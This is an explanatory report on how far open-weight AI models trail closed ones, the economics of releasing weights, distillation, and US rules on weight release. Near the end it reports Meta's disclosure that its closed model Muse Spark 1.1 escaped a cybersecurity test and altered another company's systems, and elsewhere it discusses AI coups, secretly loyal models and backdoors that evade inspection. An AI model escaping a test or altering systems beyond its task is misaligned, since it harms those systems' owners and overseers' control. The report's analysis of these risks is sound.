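The gap appears larger on a harder test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, while models from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic scored at most 10.9%. Safety filters blocked some of the two leading models' work, which lowered their scores. By late November, the Chinese open models had still not reached 12%, the top score when the benchmark came out on November 1.

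### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from how each study pairs open and closed models. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Pairing Kimi K2.6 with GPT-5 gives a lag of more than eight months, while pairing it with Gemini 3 Pro gives five. Epoch's 5% rule favors open models even more, because it can count an open model as matching a closed one that is probably slightly better.

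The date of the comparison matters too. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index for hacking and put the same model six to seven months behind. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarised Barry's finding as a comparison between the best open model at that time and the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back that far from October leads to April and Mythos Preview. Counting back CAISI's four months from August leads to the same model, so the two estimates may largely agree.

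| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on 70 hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on a simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on all subjects tested | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open model each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| 凤凰网, on Hugging Face's report | Leading open models in a combined ranking | 2 to 5 months |
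| Barry | GLM-5.3 on hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |

The lag also differs by subject. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test that ran every model in the same agent program, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks, Claude Fable 5 solved 70% and the leading model solved 74%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers the kind of work an agent would do in scientific research, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most other open models scored less than 10%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead on this benchmark.

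Mozilla found a similar split in September. Kimi K3 came first in a blind vote on website code but trailed Fable 5 by 92 points in a rating of professional work. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%. Most of the results Mozilla compared came from the models' developers, so the exact gaps are less certain than the overall pattern.

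Open-weight models may catch up more easily in programming because a computer can check the answer. A developer can set a model thousands of programming tasks, run the code it writes and reward whatever passes the tests. Broad knowledge is harder to add this way. GLM-5.3, for example, was only three points behind Claude Opus 5 on a general index in August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but it was well below the best models on a test of factual knowledge.

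### From months to ability

A lag in months does not directly show how much less an open model can do. One way to convert it uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon of the best closed models doubles every T months, then an open model with a lag of L months has the horizon that closed models had L months ago, and

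closed horizon / open horizon = 2^(L / T)

Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons (the length of task a model can complete half the time), to estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months and that closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months. On those estimates, the best closed model's time horizon is about 1.74 times the best open model's (2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 2^0.8). When the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open one can do tasks of about seven hours at the same success rate.

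A shorter lag therefore need not mean a smaller gap in ability, because closed models may also be improving faster. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and gave this doubling time as an upper limit. At that rate, the 2025 lag of six to ten months means closed models could complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models could. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024, which would make the ratio 1.6 to 2.3 for the 2026 lag of four to seven months. The gap in ability may therefore have stayed the same even though the lag fell by about a third, but these figures don't prove it, because the two doubling times come from different tasks and overlapping periods.

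Mozilla also found that the horizon of open models was doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch's figures give little support for this. Epoch put the average lag at three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and at four months in early 2026.

### What keeps the lag short

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A closed developer makes a research advance, trains a much better model and sells it widely. Other developers then work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning models and agents. In each era after the first, open models matched the era's first closed model in half the time this had taken in the previous era.

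Three eras provide little evidence of a trend, and the result depends on where the eras begin and which models represent them. The comparison also uses the first closed model of each era, which later closed models have usually surpassed by the time an open model matches it. Open models could therefore be matching that first model sooner while remaining just as far behind the newest one.

Developers behind the frontier have an advantage because they know that a result is possible, and often roughly how to get it. Open-weight developers also publish many of their methods, so one company's improvement soon reaches the others. Matching an old result also takes less compute. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about a tenth of the training compute, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

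Better training can also substantially improve an existing model, as it did with GLM-5.3. Z.ai used AI agents to build many of the simulated workspaces in which the model trained. A separate AI model graded its work, and Z.ai used a grader's verdicts only if that grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

### Distillation

A developer can also catch up without a stronger model's weights by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. It sends the stronger model many tasks through the ordinary interface, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to predict the good ones token by token.

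Training on a stronger model's answers is most useful for tasks that the weaker model can almost never do. If the weaker model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, those attempts give it one success to learn from, while a stronger model that solves the problem half the time would supply about 500. The weaker model learns only from what the answers show, however, so it has nothing to copy for the kinds of request that the stronger model refuses.

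Outsiders can't easily tell how much of an open model's ability comes from distillation. Answers that resemble a closed model's are weak evidence of distillation, since models that different companies trained separately often give similar answers. The closed developer's logs may show that somebody sent millions of suspicious requests, but not how much the answers improved a model trained on them. A clean test would be to train the same base model twice, with and without the closed model's outputs, and compare the results.

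The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. This is plausible because the public versions of closed models block much exploit work, while their answers to ordinary programming questions are easy to collect. But GLM-5.3 did far better on exploits a month later, and Z.ai describes getting there through practice on tasks. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data, so closed models' outputs may also have contributed. Cloutier and colleagues say that distillation, like reverse-engineering, speeds up copying, but they do not treat it as the whole explanation.

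If open-weight developers catch up mainly by distilling closed models, closed developers could lengthen the lag by detecting bulk requests and hiding their models' reasoning. Blocking those requests would have little effect if open-weight developers rely mostly on known methods and their own training tasks.

### What could widen the lag

Funding may be one reason open-weight models trail the frontier. Closed developers can put their revenue back into training, while a company that publishes its weights lets competitors sell the same model. weijinresearch argues in *Open-source AI Models May Slip Down the Rankings* that open models lack this source of funding, and that the effect would build up over months. Investors have so far made up for some of the missing revenue. CAISI notes that Z.ai earned only $105 million in revenue in 2025, but that its market value rose from $7 billion at its listing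 in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

Access to chips may also affect the gap, since most leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. They also report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, above the trend set by earlier reasoning models. If closed models keep improving at a faster rate, open developers will also have to speed up to keep the gap from widening.

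Developers could also stop publishing the weights of their best models. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an interface. Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released less than two weeks later, scored 151.6. Meta could have narrowed the gap that month by publishing Muse Spark's weights. The lag thus depends partly on what companies decide to release, and a few such decisions could lengthen or shorten it.

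### What the lag leaves out

All these measurements start from the date a closed developer released or announced its model. The developer had the model earlier, and may have stronger ones that it hasn't released. Raschka and Epoch both say the real gap may be larger for this reason. If a closed developer holds a model for three months before release and an open one publishes its own after two weeks, a measured lag of four months means the open developer was about six and a half months behind. The public dates are the right ones for a bank that wants to buy the best available model, but they are too favourable to open models for estimating who holds the most capable systems.

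Training aimed at particular benchmarks is a second reason to think the estimated lag is too short. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open-weight models work harder to raise scores on public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. Z.ai said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it was well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language.

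| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's odds compared with GLM-5.2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 1.4 times as high |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 5.0 times as high |

The two benchmarks also test different skills, so GLM-5.2 might just be bad at rewriting whole programs. Closed developers train with public benchmarks in mind too. But a buyer or government relying only on the public benchmark would have thought the two models were much closer than they were on the private one.

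A lead of a few months may also come to mean a larger gap in capability if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a closed developer's own models triple its rate of progress, so that the doubling time of its models' time horizons falls from 5.5 months to about 1.8. If open models still lag by 4.4 months, the ratio of closed to open time horizons rises from 1.74 to 5.3. If open developers speed up just as much, the lag shrinks to about a month and a half and the ratio stays at 1.74.

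Open developers would therefore need research help about as good as the leaders have. They can use open models or pay for public closed ones, but not use the leaders' unreleased models. Open models are already close to the leading models at ordinary software engineering, which is a large part of AI research. Their low scores on Terminal-Bench-Science suggest they would be much less help in planning and running experiments, although that benchmark covers science in general, not AI research in particular.

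## Who can run, improve and profit from released models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't choose who has the model. But a company may also be powerful because it owns the computers that run models, can afford to train a better one, or already has millions of customers. Release weakens some of these advantages more than others.

| Source of power | What release changes | What stays the same |
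|---|---|---|
| Having a model | Anyone can download a copy and keep it | The developer may have stronger models that it hasn't released |
| Running it | Any company with suitable hardware can sell access | A few companies own most of the chips and data centres |
| Training the next one | Others can build on the weights and study the design | A new frontier model still takes enormous amounts of computing, data and skilled work |
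| Reaching users | Others can put the model in their own products | Established companies keep their customers, contracts and apps |

### What it takes to run a model

A computer normally holds all of a model's weights in memory while the model runs:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At one byte each, 744 billion parameters take up 744 GB. A server with eight 80 GB chips has only 640 GB, so it can't load the model. The weights alone would need ten such chips, and Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte download would need 20. Newer chips have more memory, and eight with 141 GB each would hold the 744 GB with about 380 GB to spare. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would let them fit on the 640 GB server, usually with some loss of quality.

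The model needs some of the spare memory to store a few results from every layer for each token in the conversation, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B stores about 328,000 bytes per token. In October 2026 the average request from an AI agent contained 86,200 tokens, according to *State of AI 2026* (2026), a report from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many models. A request of that length would take up 28 GB on Llama, and a server needs separate space for each request it is working on. Many newer models store less per token.

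Many large models are now a "mixture of experts", which means that the network has many parallel parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion at a time. It needs as much memory as any other model of its size, but it runs much faster. To produce each new token for a single user, the chip has to read every weight it uses from memory, so

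tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the model on two Apple desktop computers, each with 512 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,200 GB per second. At one byte per parameter, the two together can hold the whole model. If they work one after the other, memory bandwidth limits them to about 29 tokens per second (1,200 GB per second divided by the 42 GB of weights used for each token). The limit would be about 1.5 tokens per second if the model used all its weights for every token. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) cites a figure from Apple of more than 36 tokens per second for four of these computers.

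A small company or university laboratory could buy such a set-up, but renting is often cheaper. A data centre can read the weights once and use them for many customers' requests, so each token costs less when the servers are busy, while the owner of a private machine bears its full cost. Most users of large open-weight models will therefore still depend on other people's computers, but they can choose which provider to use.

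That choice affects prices. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, according to Mozilla. Its customers could look for another company running the same weights, whereas Anthropic's customers would have to change models to avoid a similar increase.

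Smaller models run on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. At half a byte per parameter it takes up 17.5 GB, which fits on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. Nobody can raise the price or withdraw the owner's access. But smaller models are considerably less capable. In September, Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the overall leader on a general index, and the best model for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. The best open-weight model of any size was three points behind.

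### What it takes to train the next model

Nagle and Yue put the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Some reported figures are much lower. In 2024, DeepSeek reported that training V3 had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, which a company entering the field would also have to pay for, along with engineers who know what to try.

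People who start from released weights avoid most of this cost, as the developers of Latxa and Meditron did with Llama 2. They can also improve a model greatly with further training if they have enough computing power and good training tasks. The tasks are a growing obstacle. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that the most valuable ingredients for coding agents are now the simulated environments they practise in and the prompts that give them tasks. Developers can easily keep both secret. A download of GLM-5.3, for instance, doesn't include the workspaces Z.ai built to train it.

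Release therefore makes it much easier to improve a model for a particular job than to overtake its developer. The companies that have caught up with the frontier also had many chips and researchers of their own. Even they may be short of computing power, and Interconnects notes that the leading Chinese laboratories constantly complain about the shortage.

### Usage and spending

The share of AI work that runs on open-weight models has grown quickly, at least among customers of services that offer many models. On OpenRouter, one such service, open-weight models processed 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. On AI Gateway, a similar service run by the web hosting company Vercel, the open-weight share rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July, according to Vercel. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson,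 2026) reports that it reached 56% in August. Open-weight models' share of spending has lagged well behind their share of tokens.

| Service and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73% to 78% | Just over 25% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% |

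These shares imply a large difference in price. If open-weight models have 78% of tokens and 26% of spending, the average closed token costs

(74 / 22) / (26 / 78) ≈ 10 times as much

as the average open one. With 73% of tokens the ratio is just under 8. Nagle and Yue's averages for summer 2025, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, also give a ratio of about 8. List prices at the top of the market are closer together. By Mozilla's comparison in September, the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and 30% as much as Claude Fable 5.

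Token counts overstate how much work the open models do. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so the same text counts many times. By November, agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 21% of its requests. Services charge little for text the model has recently processed and stored. On average, a new input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a stored one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a stored one.

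The average price per million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 to $0.14 between early January and late November. According to the company's estimates, reported in 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), reuse of stored text contributed 33% of the fall, customers' moves to cheaper open-weight models 28%, and the rising share of input tokens 16%. Releasing weights clearly helped, but a good part of the fall would still have happened if everyone had used closed models with the same reuse of stored text and the same shift toward input tokens.

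Usage within the open-weight group is concentrated. Seven of OpenRouter's ten most-used suppliers of open-weight models are Chinese developers, and they account for 83% of the open-weight group's tokens. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to December 7, more than the other nine models in the top ten combined. This gives DeepSeek less control than the same share would give a closed developer, because other companies can run the model. But a fault in its weights would affect a great many users at once.

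None of these figures describes the whole market. Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of paid model use in 2025. Its data leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, most companies' direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic, and everything people run on their own machines. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, so Nagle and Yue think its data probably exaggerate the use of open models. Vercel's customers may well be similar. Lambert (2026) calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?*. He also tracks the sales of start-ups that mainly host open models. Amazon and Microsoft probably host much more, but Lambert has not seen them publish separate figures for open models.

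*State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. It concluded that people use closed models for valuable tasks and open ones for bulk work. The price comparison can't show what happens when a given quality gets cheaper, because more expensive models are usually better. In 2026, paid use on OpenRouter grew 52-fold while the average price fell by 84%, although better agents also contributed to the growth.

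In an essay for Interconnects, Lambert predicts that profits will stay divided in much the same way, with a few frontier companies forming an oligopoly, as in today's cloud market. Lambert expects businesses built on open models to create more value in total, but to share it among many companies with lower margins. The spending figures fit the prediction of an oligopoly. The prediction about open models depends on the value that a hospital or software company gains from running a model, which token counts don't measure.

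### Why buyers paid more for closed models

In 2025 many buyers chose closed models over open ones that looked better on price and benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue matched prices and use on OpenRouter with scores on four benchmarks. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on graduate-level science questions and cost about a sixth as much. One of Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in both science and programming and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but developers used GPT-4.1 far more.

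To see how large the effect was overall, Nagle and Yue fitted the equation

log(tokens) = a + b × log(price) + c × benchmark scores + d × open

where "open" separates open models from closed ones. Depending on which benchmarks and controls they included, d was between about −1.0 and −2.1. Since e^−1.0 is 0.37 and e^−2.1 is 0.12, an open model got 63% to 88% less use than a closed one with the same price and scores. These are correlations, and Nagle and Yue don't claim that being open caused the difference.

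Nagle and Yue then calculated what would happen if every customer using a closed model switched to an open one whenever it was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. Average prices would fall by about 70%. They scaled this up to the whole market, and their preferred estimate of the savings was $24.8 billion for 2025. This is probably too high as a forecast, since closed developers would cut their prices before losing that many customers. Nagle and Yue also point out that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model.

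The savings that open models already provided, estimated by the same method, were much smaller. Without those models, their users would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more across the market.

The buyers may have had good reasons. A company that spent months adjusting its prompts to one model has to repeat some of that work to switch to another. A buyer can sue a large supplier if things go wrong. Benchmarks may also miss differences in reliability. Nagle and Yue's list of explanations also includes mistakes, such as not noticing that a better model has come out, or believing that a Chinese model running on an American server sends data to China. They could not measure how much each explanation contributed.

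Events in 2026 suggest that the benchmarks did miss something. OpenRouter reports that in January and February only a few companies had models that could work well as agents. Open-weight models became good enough during the year, and their share of agents' work then rose rapidly. Many customers who had stayed with closed models were evidently willing to switch once open-weight models could do the job. If brand loyalty or ignorance had been holding them back, they would probably have switched more slowly.

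Cost was another reason to switch. The bank UBS reported in June 2026 that about 60% of companies were limiting their spending on AI, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Many send easy tasks to cheap models and keep the expensive ones for complex reasoning or important code. Anthropic charged $5 to $50 per million output tokens at the time. One large bank ran Qwen on its own computers to offset the cost of models such as Claude. Companies like this one use open weights without leaving their supplier of closed models, although they may now be able to bargain for a lower price.

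Running an open model as part of a real product is still harder than trying one out. In May 2026 Mozilla and the research company SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But 51% of those using open models had them in production, meaning in a product or system that people relied on, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

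Developers using open models complained more often about the cost of computing (27%), security or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) than about poor performance (17%). Among companies that used closed models, 54% of small businesses and 73% of large enterprises had them in production. For open models, the share was between 53% and 57% across company sizes. SlashData concludes that companies can't overcome these obstacles just by spending more, and that open models need better hosting and tools. Large enterprises might also prefer closed models because their legal departments want a supplier's guarantees. The survey doesn't rule this out, and better tools would not change that preference.

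### Why companies publish weights

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to model how developers decide how open to make their models and how other companies then choose which model to build on. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers that release weights must therefore expect later benefits or have goals other than profit.

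Some companies that release models expect to sell a product that people use with them. Economists call such products complements, and when one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. Nvidia sells chips, and its Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is free on OpenRouter, was the ninth most-used model there in early December. Amazon, which sells cloud computing, released the weights of its model Ergo that month. Meta earns money from apps and advertising, so it gains if the models it needs are cheap and no rival can charge it for access. A free model can also hurt competitors that sell something similar, since they can't charge much more for the same work.

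Start-ups may publish weights to become known and to encourage others to build software around their models. They can still sell access to those models, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai do. It is less clear who pays for the Chinese releases. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) suggests that state subsidies probably play some part, though outsiders can't tell how much. Artzi adds that if Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, American companies' customers are paying for much of the research behind the free models.

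These motives can weaken as a developer gets better. Habibi's *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models a company that compares the long-term value of an open model, Vᴼ, with that of a closed one, Vᶜ. In simplified form, the value of staying open is

Vᴼ(q) = max over K of [profit(q, K) + β × Vᴼ(q + ψK + φK′)]

q is the model's quality, K is what the company invests in it, K′ is what outsiders invest, and β measures how much the company cares about the future. The term φK′ represents the improvements outsiders make for free, which are the attraction of openness. But each improvement in quality adds more to the value of a closed model than to that of an open one. Habibi proves that near q*, the quality at which the two are equally valuable, a model is worth more closed if its quality is above q* and more open if it is below. A stronger rival also lowers the value of closing. Companies that are behind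 therefore have more reason to publish than companies in the lead.

Meta's recent history fits this fairly well. It published the Llama models from 2023 to 2025, then offered Muse Spark only through an interface in April 2026. In August it released the much smaller Muse Glimmer, and on October 15 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats this as a return to openness with limits. One limit was which model Meta would share. According to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), Meta had launched the more capable Muse Wonder three days earlier and kept it closed for security and performance reasons.

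Meta gives different reasons. It says that it wants people to be free to run advanced models anywhere, including at home, and that the open version passed the company's risk tests after extra safety training. Both accounts could be true, since a company can believe in openness and still publish models only when it gives up little by doing so.

This makes open weights an unreliable protection for anyone who builds on them. A company that stops releasing models can't take back the old ones, so a bank using Muse Spark Open can keep it. But the model will fall behind as others improve, and the bank has no right to the next one. The protection is strongest while several developers with different motives keep publishing, because if one stops, users can still get new models from the others.

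### Release as a check on power

Supporters of open weights often argue that nobody should have to trust a few companies with such an important technology. The July letter published by Microsoft says that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, says in 龙's article that locking AI away with a few companies doesn't make it safe. The evidence on prices supports the economic part of this argument. Customers of open-weight models can choose among hosts, and many have switched to those models from closed ones.

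Large companies still own much of the infrastructure that open models run on. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services both sell access to models such as DeepSeek's, so some of the money spent on open models goes to the same firms as before. Widder, Whittaker and West raised this objection in 2024. The letter partly concedes it by calling on governments to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing and to invest in shared data and tools. But the objection goes too far if it means that release changes nothing, because 16 companies competing to run a model have less power over its users than one company would, even if all 16 buy their chips from Nvidia.

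Scott Alexander is more concerned with personal independence. In the August essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that open weights could decide whether people in a future that depends on AI are "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". Users of a closed model have to accept its owner's rules, unlike people who have the weights. But Alexander notes that people who have a released model can use it without being able to improve it. In 2016, when OpenAI planned to be open, Alexander and others feared that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a frontier laboratory. The cost of training has made that less likely.

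That limit is good for safety but bad for independence. A yeoman farmer could save seed from one harvest to plant the next, whereas a person with released weights can adapt the model to new work but has to wait for a company to publish a substantially better one. Released weights are still worth having for work that today's models do well, but they are worth less in competition with someone who always has the newest model.

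In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more extreme danger. Seizing a country has traditionally required the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could do much of this work instead. They worry about AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful abilities. One remedy they propose is ensuring that several independent groups have access to those abilities.

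Publishing weights would give more groups, including journalists, courts and opposition parties, access to the released model. But the dangerous group might have a better, secret model and far more computers. A government that can run a million copies of a model has an advantage over critics who can run a hundred, even if the weights are identical. Critics also can't count on finding a secret loyalty by inspecting the weights, because a well-made backdoor may escape detection. Giving courts, legislatures and outside auditors access to closed models could also achieve Davidson and colleagues' aim, without giving criminals access.

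The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different problem in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom thought the short-term effects of openness would be mostly good, but that sharing source code, research and perhaps capabilities could bring competitors closer together just as AI became very powerful. A developer would then find it harder to stop for safety work. If a precaution takes d months, the leader can afford it without being overtaken only if

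d < the lead over the nearest competitor

How long the leader can safely wait depends on its lead over its nearest competitor. Suppose one closed rival is a month behind and the best open-weight developer is four months behind. A release that cuts the four months to three does not change how long the leader can wait. Release adds to the pressure if the open-weight developer is the nearest competitor, or if the published weights help the nearest competitor catch up. It could also add pressure if politicians see a strong Chinese model and demand that American companies hurry. The argument applies even more to published research methods, which help others train their next model more directly than finished weights do.

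Dario Amodei thinks the debate about open weights distracts from a greater danger. His main fear, in July's statement for Anthropic, is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or severe repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are open, and he says the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services. He wants the United States to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines for making them, and to act against large-scale distillation.

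This is a good argument against treating a ban on open weights as a defence against foreign governments. A state can keep its best model secret whatever companies publish, and the Chinese army doesn't get weaker when American businesses stop using Qwen. Chip controls are meant to limit the hardware the army would need to train and run a stronger model. Delangue, however, predicts that if China keeps leading in open models, it could lead in AI overall within a year or two. Popular models may well attract researchers and customers, but the number of people using DeepSeek on American servers does not show how many chips a Chinese laboratory has for its next training run.

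Amodei's remedies also fail to address much of what supporters of openness fear. Keeping chips from China would help American companies, including Anthropic, stay ahead, but it would not restrict what those companies or the US government did with the lead. Open weights give outsiders some independence from both, limited by the ability of the best released model and the number of copies they can afford to run.

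## How governments and licences regulate the release of weights

A government that wants to stop a dangerous model from spreading has the most control before the weights are public. After that, no single company can switch the model off, so rules have to apply to anyone who stores, runs or uses a copy.

| Where a rule applies | What it can do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Make developers report large runs, write safety plans and guard unreleased weights | Developers in other countries |
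| Release | Require tests, delay publication or forbid it | Copies made after publication |
| Hosting sites | Remove download pages | Saved copies and file-sharing networks |
| Cloud providers | Refuse to run a model, or check who is renting the chips | Private hardware and foreign data centres |
| Users | Forbid some uses, or require companies to disclose which model they use | People who hide what they run |

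On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An order to Z.ai could not have disabled GLM-5.3 for all users once its weights were public.

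Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks people exaggerate this difference. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), he argues that most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban can reach. He says a banned model would move to the dark web, where ordinary companies and users would avoid it.

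Banning the use of a model whose weights are already public would probably deter ordinary users, but it would not retrieve the copies. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the first LLaMA with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta never got them back. A ban would work best on the largest models, which need servers to run, though a criminal could rent servers abroad. It would also take the model away from law-abiding reviewers unless the law made an exception for them.

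### The American exemption

American policy on open weights has been permissive under two presidents. In July 2024 the NTIA recommended that the government not yet restrict open weights, but monitor their risks and be ready to act. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of some closed models. The rule excluded published weights. The essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion because it left most open development outside the controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

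In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how much hacking ability makes a system a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence for publishing a model.

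White House officials finished the detailed framework for testing AI models in August. It would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who are cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that companies may disagree with the White House about what counts as state-of-the-art. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders know about the exemption only from anonymous sources.

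Reasonable arguments support the exemption. Open models have so far trailed the best closed ones, and they give customers cheaper alternatives. A review might also delay American developers while their Chinese competitors publish freely. An article in Just Security warns that shutting down open development in the United States would lead governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere to build on Chinese models. But that is an argument against a ban, and a 30-day test is much milder.

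Testing an open model is useful even though anyone can remove its safeguards, because a test can measure what the model does without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such tests matter more when safeguards are easy to remove. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply to the claim that testing open models is pointless. He argues that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out.

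MacCarthy also cites Meta, which disclosed in August that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had escaped a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. At the time, Meta was planning to publish the weights of a successor. MacCarthy does not think that plan justifies exempting the successor from the same tests.

The exemption makes little difference while open models are well below the threshold, since the framework would not cover them. It starts to matter when an American open model reaches the threshold, which is when an advance test would be most useful. Because of the exemption, government testers might not examine such a model until after its release. The exemption does spare small developers and people who make derivative models a process designed for companies like OpenAI, but a high threshold would spare nearly all of them without an explicit exemption.

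### Chinese models

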